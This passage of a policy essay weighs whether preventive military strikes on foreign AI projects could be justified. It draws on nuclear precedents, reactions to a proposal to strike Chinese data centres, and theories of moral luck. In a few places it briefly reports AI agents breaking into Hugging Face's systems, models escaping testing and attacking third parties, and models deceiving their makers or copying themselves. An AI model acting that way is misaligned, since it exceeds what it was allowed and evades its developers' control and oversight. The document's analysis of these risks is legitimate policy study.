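The Gulf attacks are better evidence about harm to bystanders. Countries outside the conflict suffered, and they quickly found 135 sponsors for a resolution complaining about the attacks. A state that bombs a data centre with foreign customers should expect a similar response, unless it can veto the resolution. Even with a veto, it would have to deal with governments whose citizens had lost access to their banking apps.

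The July claim bears on how the attacked state itself might react. If the Guards were telling the truth, they hit a data centre because American forces had hit a nuclear site. This suggests that a country with few ways of reaching its attacker's territory may attack that country's companies in neighbouring states, and the same could happen after an attack on an AI project. In the earlier formula, such retaliation belongs in *B*, the expected deaths from backlash, or at least in a version of *B* that also counts damage.

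### Reactions to the proposal to strike Chinese data centres

The reactions to Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS relate more directly to preventive strikes, but they were reactions to a document rather than an attack. They also followed press coverage that tended to present his request that officials study strikes as a call for bombing.

The angriest reply was the Global Times editorial. It presented the report as close to official policy, noting that Kurt Campbell, a founder of CNAS, later worked in the White House. It also complained that the mainstream American media had mostly ignored the story, and said this silence "amounts to indulging and feeding war fever". Some lawyers likewise took the silence over al-Kibar as a sign of acceptance, but that inference is weaker here because editors ignore most think-tank reports, and the United States had neither done anything nor claimed a right that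 anyone needed to reject.

A more careful commentary on the Chinese-language news site Huaqiao Wang acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but argued that even discussing such strikes openly poisons the atmosphere. It added that competition over technology is no reason for war.

China's foreign ministry does not seem to have commented on the proposal, although it argued with Washington about AI that week. On 8 September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. The next day the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the United States to stop making false accusations and said that the two countries, as AI powers, should cooperate, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国外交部：中美都是AI大国 应加强合作*. A summit between the two presidents was weeks away. Beijing may have thought that an official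 protest would give the report more importance than it deserved, and a newspaper editorial let it show anger without committing the government to anything.

An entry in an AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, could easily lead readers to overestimate how many people objected to the proposal. The entry, titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, classifies the proposal as a hazard and describes it as "widely criticized as reckless". But an AI system generated that text, and the site carries a disclaimer that its entries do not represent the views of the OECD or its members. The phrase seems to be based on a remark by the arms analyst William Hartung to the South China Morning Post. He may well be right, but the entry does not show how other analysts or any government judged the idea.

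The September reactions show that Chinese commentators would treat a strike as an act of war, which was already clear. They are almost no guide to how third countries would react. Much of the reaction to a real attack would come from countries such as India, Brazil and the Gulf states, which had no reason to comment on a report.

### What could change the reception

Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more tolerant of sabotage as they understand the danger of AI. A serious AI accident is the most likely way for that to happen quickly. No government can yet point to an AI disaster as it can to Hiroshima. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and killed thousands of people, a state that then attacked AI facilities could at least cite a disaster that everyone had seen.

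Other states' reactions would depend heavily on whose system was attacked. After an accident in one country, other governments might excuse an attack on the same company's next project, but they would have much less reason to excuse that country's attack on someone else's. TechRadar makes a similar point against the United States, observing that only American companies have developed models that often escape testing and attack third parties.

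The nearest thing to such an accident so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. The response was domestic. OpenAI paused some of its training, and a senator opened an inquiry, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). Nobody died in the break-in, and a worse accident might frighten other governments much more, but that would not necessarily make them favour force. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. An AI disaster might likewise make inspections easier to negotiate, which would make it harder for an attacker to claim that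 it had no alternative.

Shared standards could also change how other states react to an attack, by creating duties that a state could break. The American and Chinese presidents discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. In September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). China's own statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The next exchange is due by November, and the two governments have not announced any common standards.

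Governments might agree to report very large training runs, for example, or to keep humans in charge of AI research. A government that secretly broke such a promise would be in something like Syria's position, and its friends would find it awkward to defend. This would help an attacker only if other governments believed the breach had happened. The IAEA's reports gave them a common set of facts about Iran, but two rivals accusing each other through a private channel would not give them shared evidence of a breach.

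A breach of agreed standards would not by itself excuse bombing, since governments divided over the attack on Iran even though the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its safeguards obligations. Standards agreed by two countries would bind only those two, so they would not give either a better reason to strike a project in a third.

A working channel might even lead other governments to judge an attack more harshly. Israel could have taken its evidence about al-Kibar to the IAEA, but until September 2026 a government worried about a Chinese or American AI project could say it had no obvious place to raise its concerns. If either country now attacked the other's project without using the channel first, other governments could ask why, and an attacker worried about secrecy or delay would struggle to answer.

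## Whether later events can show that an attack was right

A government that bombed an AI project and faced protests could still hope that opinion would later shift in its favour, as it did for Israel after 1991. People who say history has vindicated an attack seldom specify which part of the attacker's case later discoveries support.

### Four claims in one

Retrospective vindication usually runs together four claims:

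- the threat was real;
- the attack reduced it;
- the attacker had good reason at the time to think so;
- the attacker had the right to use force.

Documents and equipment from the target country can largely settle whether the threat was real. In August 2026, for example, inspectors in Syria found the fuel that the reactor at al-Kibar would have burned. Intentions are harder to establish, because a leader may leave no record of them or may change his mind.

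Nobody can settle from physical evidence whether the attack reduced the threat, because that requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the attack.

Whether the attacker had good reason to attack depends on what it knew at the time, so the important records are in its own archives, such as the minutes of Olmert's cabinet. A later discovery can help indirectly by showing that the attacker's informants were reliable, but the attacker must also have had grounds for trusting them when it acted.

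Whether a state had the right to use force depends on moral and legal principles as well as facts. Later discoveries can change the verdict of someone whose principle depends on the facts discovered, but they cannot establish which principle to hold. For example, a Grotian thinks that wanting a weapon is not yet a wrong, so proof that Saddam wanted a bomb would not persuade him that the Osirak raid was right, though proof that Iraq had been about to attack would. In 1991 inspectors in Iraq found strong evidence that Saddam wanted a bomb, and the raid's admirers treated it as proof of all four claims.

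### Moral luck

Some philosophers think that results can affect the moral verdict itself, not just our knowledge of the facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the phrase "moral luck" in the 1970s and expected it to sound like an oxymoron, because many people think that luck cannot affect morality.

Williams's main example is a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who deserts his family to paint. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams argues that only success could justify the choice, so any justification has to come afterwards. But Williams adds that even if the painter succeeds, he may be unable to justify himself to the people he abandoned, who can still reproach him. The families of those killed in a raid are in a similar position. They did not choose to take the risk, and many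 of them gain nothing if the raid succeeds.

Williams also separates luck that belongs to the project from luck that comes from outside it. If the painter injures his hand on the voyage out, his project fails without showing whether he was wrong to try, whereas twenty years of bad painting would show that he was. Williams applies this distinction mainly to failures, but it is also useful for successes. Israel's reasons for attacking Osirak centered on whether the reactor could have made enough plutonium for a bomb, not on Saddam's later invasion of Kuwait, which made the raid look so valuable.

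In *Moral Luck*, Nagel (1979) uses the term for cases where we still judge people for something that depends largely on factors beyond their control. A lorry driver who has neglected his brakes will blame himself far more if a child runs into the road than if none does, although his negligence is the same. Nagel finds the same pattern in politics. The Decembrists, Russian officers who led a revolt against the tsar in 1825, would be heroes if they had won, but because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. Nagel says that someone who starts a violent revolution against an authoritarian regime and succeeds "will be justified by the outcome".

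Nagel attaches two conditions that limit how far this helps a defender of Osirak. Some acts are so bad, or so risky, that no result can make them right. And the verdict afterwards must follow from a conditional judgment that anyone could have made beforehand, such as "if this works he will be justified, and if it fails he will have caused great suffering for nothing". The outcome decides which half of the judgment applies. An attacker who wants credit if the target turns out to have been a bomb workshop must therefore accept, before finding out, that he will deserve blame if it was a pharmacy.

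Nagel does not claim to have solved the problem. He admits that it also seems rational to judge a decision by the probabilities at the time and ignore what happened afterwards. For raids, the distinction between facts and evidence removes some of the puzzle. If Iraq was going to make a bomb at Osirak, that fact already counted in the raid's favour in 1981, even though people learned it only later, so the raid did not become justified on the facts in 1991. Attackers who bombed on a rumour and happened to hit a bomb workshop, as in the earlier example, would be like the driver with bad brakes who gets home safely. They would have less harm to answer for, but they would still have been reckless.

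### What would have happened otherwise

After a raid, the public usually sees only that no bomb has appeared. A raid that prevented a bomb can look the same for years as a raid on a programme that would not have produced one, so people learn very little from the absence of a bomb.

In the earlier invented example, a strike that removed 60 per cent of the danger cut the chance of a weapon from 10 per cent to 4. Suppose an observer thinks the strike was equally likely to have worked this well or to have done nothing. The chance that no weapon would appear was 96 per cent if the strike worked and 90 per cent if it did nothing. So if no weapon appears, the observer's confidence that the strike worked should rise from 50 per cent to only about 52 per cent. If a weapon does appear, that confidence should fall to about 29 per cent.

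Now suppose the observer had thought the threat 90 per cent likely to mature. The same strike would cut this to 36 per cent, and if no weapon appeared, the observer's confidence that the strike had worked should rise from 50 to about 86 per cent. Years without a weapon are strong evidence for a strike only if one was already fairly sure of the danger, and the two sides usually disagree about that.

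The claim that an attack frightened other governments out of seeking a bomb is even harder to check. After the June 2025 strikes on Iran, the strategist Matthew Kroenig wrote that leaders everywhere must now consider that starting an illegal nuclear programme could bring "a devastating confrontation with the Pentagon". The Hill's opinion article *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects his suggestion that bombing is a promising way to control arms. Kroenig may be right about some governments, but outsiders cannot tell a government that quietly dropped the idea of a bomb from one that never had it.

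Knowing the outcome also distorts people's memory of how likely it had seemed, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In the 1970s Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and told different groups different endings. Students who had been told an ending tended to rate it as likelier than students who had been told none. After Saddam invaded Kuwait, his boasts of the 1970s looked like warnings that everyone should have heeded, but an analyst in 1981 had to weigh them against the presence of French technicians on the site and the jailing of Iraqi scientists.

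### Programmes that nobody bombed

One way round the problem is to look at programmes that a government feared just as much but did not attack. Fuhrmann lists several in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. The last column of the table adds what happened next.

| Who considered attacking | Target | When | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China's nuclear plants | Early 1960s | China tested a bomb in 1964 |
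| Egypt | Israel's reactor at Dimona | 1967 | Israel built nuclear weapons, which it has never acknowledged |
| Soviet Union | South Africa's Y Plant | 1970s | South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them |
| India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | 1982 to 1987 | Pakistan tested bombs in 1998 |
| United States | North Korea's nuclear plants | 1994 | A deal froze the known plutonium work until 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 |

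All five programmes produced a bomb, as the governments that worried about them had feared. But none of the five countries has used a bomb against the country that considered attacking it. This comparison is important for Osirak because defenders of that strike tend to assume that an Iraqi bomb would have led to disaster.

The Chinese case has the best records. President Kennedy expected a Chinese test to be the worst event of the 1960s. According to an official who heard him, he wondered whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear plants. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) shows from declassified papers that his officials began contingency planning for air attacks, discussed sabotage with the government in Taiwan, and sounded out the Soviet Union about joint action, which it refused.

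The intelligence behind these plans was poor. Air Force analysts thought China might test a bomb in late 1961, and the CIA's best guess was 1963. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, and it contained uranium, although American analysts had expected plutonium. A raid aimed at the plutonium work might have missed the plant that produced the uranium.

Robert Johnson, an analyst at the State Department, argued in 1963 that a nuclear China would behave more cautiously than Kennedy feared. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a June 1964 paper in which Robert Johnson warned that the United States could not be sure of destroying all of China's capability, and that China could rebuild. That September, President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. The president was also facing an election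 and wanted to avoid a confrontation.

Burr and Richelson conclude that Robert Johnson's view was far more accurate than Kennedy's fears, and that an attack would "undoubtedly have done far more harm than good". They can say this with some confidence because China got the bomb and did not attack its neighbours with it. If American aircraft had destroyed the programme in 1964, nobody would have seen a nuclear-armed China behave cautiously. Mao Zedong's careless talk about nuclear war would now look like proof of what the raid had prevented, and the raid's supporters might have been grateful for it.

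Defenders of prevention can still draw an argument from the Chinese case. George Rathjens, of the American arms control agency, objected at the time that Robert Johnson gave too little weight to the effect of a Chinese bomb on other countries' nuclear plans. India tested a device in 1974, partly with China in mind, and Pakistan followed India. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Kahuta, then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and the machines that Stuxnet attacked at Natanz descended from his designs. An attack in 1964 might have prevented this spread, or it might have started a war with China and left India with the same fears. Because we can't know which, praise of restraint is also uncertain, though less so, since we know that the feared Chinese attacks did not come.

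Indira Gandhi approved plans for an Indian raid on Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann thinks the raid would possibly, perhaps probably, have led to war. Judging preventive force only by the raids that went ahead leaves out the wars that cancelled raids might have caused.

### Iraq in 2003

The invasion of Iraq looks bad in hindsight, because the attackers searched the country afterwards and did not find what they had feared. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, reported in autumn 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. If what inspectors found in 1991 counted in favour of the Osirak raid, these findings must count against the invasion.

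The search could be this thorough only because American soldiers occupied the country, and bombing alone would have revealed much less. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days to weaken its weapons programmes, and Fuhrmann thinks they hit only one site connected with nuclear work. The UN inspectors had left just before the bombing, and Iraq did not let them back until late 2002. No Iraqi bomb appeared in those four years, but Western governments became more suspicious. If they had sent aircraft again in 2003 instead of an army, they could have claimed to have destroyed weapons that did not exist, and few outsiders could have disproved it.

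Defenders of the invasion then turned to Saddam's intentions to justify it. The Survey Group had also concluded that he wanted to resume his weapons work once sanctions ended, so defenders could say the threat was real but further off than they had thought. That may be true, but governments made a different claim before the war, and a distant threat leaves time for other measures. If attackers can redefine the threat after seeing the evidence, they can nearly always claim to have been right about something.

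Hindsight can also be unfair to those who invaded. In 2002, even intelligence services in countries that opposed the war suspected that Iraq had such weapons, though many people now find it obvious that it had none. The stronger criticism is based on what governments could have known at the time. UN inspectors were back at work in Iraq, and about two weeks before the invasion ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. More time would have improved the evidence, but the United States and Britain chose not to wait.

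### Counting the attacks

In *Attacking the Atom*, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) examine 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 and conclude that such strikes achieve more than sceptics think but less than advocates claim. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective, because bombers missed or because the attackers did not know where the important plants were.

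Only two of the sixteen attacks took place in peacetime, the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria (Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*). The finding about peacetime delay therefore rests on two cases, and historians still dispute the effect of one of them. Braut-Hegghammer, who wrote the reassessment of Osirak, counts three "discriminate" attacks in her Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She adds the sabotage of a heavy water plant in occupied Norway during the Second World War and excludes bombing that was part of a wider campaign.

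*Attacking the Atom* concludes that the attacks that delayed a programme came well before any threat was imminent, when international law gives them the least support. A likely reason for the delays is that a young programme often depends on one building, as in Iraq and Syria, while an older one has spread out. But young programmes are also the most likely to fail on their own. If an attacker destroys a project that would have collapsed anyway, the attack will seem to have prevented a bomb, and early attacks will look more effective than they are.

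Attackers do not choose their targets at random, either. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) compares strikes that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other side might use a bomb, and neither retaliation nor international condemnation seemed to deter them. The version published in 2010 links attacks strongly to earlier violent conflict. According to the paper's entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, another team later ran the same data and code and got the same estimate, but did not check whether it holds under other methods.

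The programmes that nobody bombed are an imperfect comparison. Israel had fought Iraq several times, so an Iraqi bomb may have been more dangerous to Israel than a South African one was to the Soviet Union. But the United States had also fought China, in Korea, barely ten years before Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme.

### Vindicating an attack on an AI project

Suppose a state destroys a foreign data centre a month before its owner plans to start an intelligence recursion, and ten years pass without a catastrophe. The attacker's supporters would say the strike saved the world, and sceptics would say nothing was going to happen. Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe very likely, could reasonably take its absence as strong evidence that the strike had worked, but someone who had put the danger at 1 in 10,000 would learn almost nothing from it.

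Inspecting the ruins of an AI facility would not help much in judging whether the attack was right, since broken chips show only how much computing power their owner had. The algorithms and engineers would probably be somewhere else.

Braut-Hegghammer guesses that an attack on a nuclear programme will discourage countries with very little nuclear technology, have mixed effects on those in the middle, and perhaps speed up those that have mastered the whole process. The leading AI developers are closest to the last group, because they already know how to build the systems that a rival fears, so an attack might speed up their work too. She also warns that attacks can give outsiders a false sense of security. Other countries might be unable to tell whether a rival had given up superintelligence or moved the work to a hidden site, and the attacking government would have every reason to announce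 that the rival had given up.

If the target's owner later resumed the work in the open and nothing went wrong, that would be evidence against the attacker's original fear. It would not disprove the fear, because the attack might have made the owner more careful, but the attacker should still expect to lose some credit.

The best other evidence might come from captured records. If the project's own files described a plan to disable other countries' nuclear forces, they would show that the danger of misuse was real. Test results might show that a model had deceived its makers or tried to copy itself, but that would be weaker evidence about what its successors would have done. None of these records would show that bombing was the only way to stop the project.

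People who left the project could explain what its leaders wanted and what warnings they had ignored, but such witnesses can be unreliable. Khidhir Hamza exaggerated about Iraq, and an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, admitted in 2011 that he had made up the mobile germ-weapon laboratories that Colin Powell described to the Security Council in February 2003. Investigators should give most weight to testimony that the witness had a reason to withhold, or that matches records the witness had never seen.

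The most dramatic evidence would be a disaster at a similar project elsewhere. It would show that such systems can escape control, and many people would think that the attacker had been right. But the attacked project might not have been as dangerous, since the other laboratory might have been more careless or used a different method. A disaster of the kind the attacker feared would also mean that the attack had not protected the world from it. It would support the attacker's judgment of the danger but weaken any claim that the attack had reduced it, unless the attacker could show that the attack had delayed matters long enough for others to prepare.

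Luck would matter a great deal if the target belonged to a nuclear power. An attack that carried a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war would probably not cause one, and the attacker's leaders could then cite the peace as proof of their good judgment. Nagel's exception for acts "so risky" that no result can make them all right seems to fit such an attack. Whether it does depends on how sure the attacker could have been about what would happen without the attack, and someone who was nearly certain of human extinction would deny that the risk was excessive. Both sides would have to argue from the evidence available before the attack, because the absence of a war afterwards supports neither.

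### Whether a review could settle it

Buchanan and Keohane propose that an impartial body examine the attacker's claims after an attack. It could not settle everything, but it could settle more than newspapers and memoirs have. The hardest task would be estimating the attack's effect, which the body would need to do to judge whether the force was proportionate.

Britain's inquiry into the Iraq war, led by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, read the government's secret papers and interviewed the ministers. It found that Britain had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options, and that the government had presented the threat with a certainty that the intelligence did not justify. These findings concern the evidence at the time, which is what a review can judge best. The inquiry declined to say whether the war was legal, which it thought was a matter for a court. It took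 seven years. If a review of an attack on an AI facility took as long, developers would have replaced the targeted system several times before it finished, and the leaders who ordered the attack would probably have left office, as Tony Blair had.

The inquiry examined only its own side. A review of an attack on an AI project would also need the target's files. The Iraq Survey Group got Iraq's files because the Iraqi government had fallen, but nobody will occupy China or the United States, so reviewers could not get a company's training records that way. The target might cooperate if it expected the records to clear it. It might refuse if it expected otherwise, or if it had trade secrets to protect, so reviewers could treat a refusal as mildly suspicious at most. The AI inspectors that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine might help if both sides ever trusted one.

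A smaller reform would not need the target's consent. Before attacking, a government could write down its evidence, what it expected the project to do and by when, how much delay it hoped to gain, and what later finding would show that it was wrong. It could then publish a cryptographic hash of the document, a short code computed from the text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The target would learn nothing from the code. Years later the government could release the document, and anyone could check that it was the original. This would have made it much harder for the governments that invaded Iraq to shift their justification from Iraq's weapons to its intentions.

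A government could still write dishonest predictions, or publish several codes and release only the document whose predictions came true. Requiring governments to lodge a single code per attack with a neutral body would prevent the second abuse. A government could also refuse to release its document, but other governments would know that it existed and could draw their own conclusions.

Buchanan and Keohane also want those who opposed an attack to answer for their statements, and the same method would work for these opponents. A government that insisted a foreign project was harmless could record its reasons and the evidence that would change its mind. This record would be most useful where nobody attacked, because the project would then go ahead and everyone could compare the prediction with what the project did.
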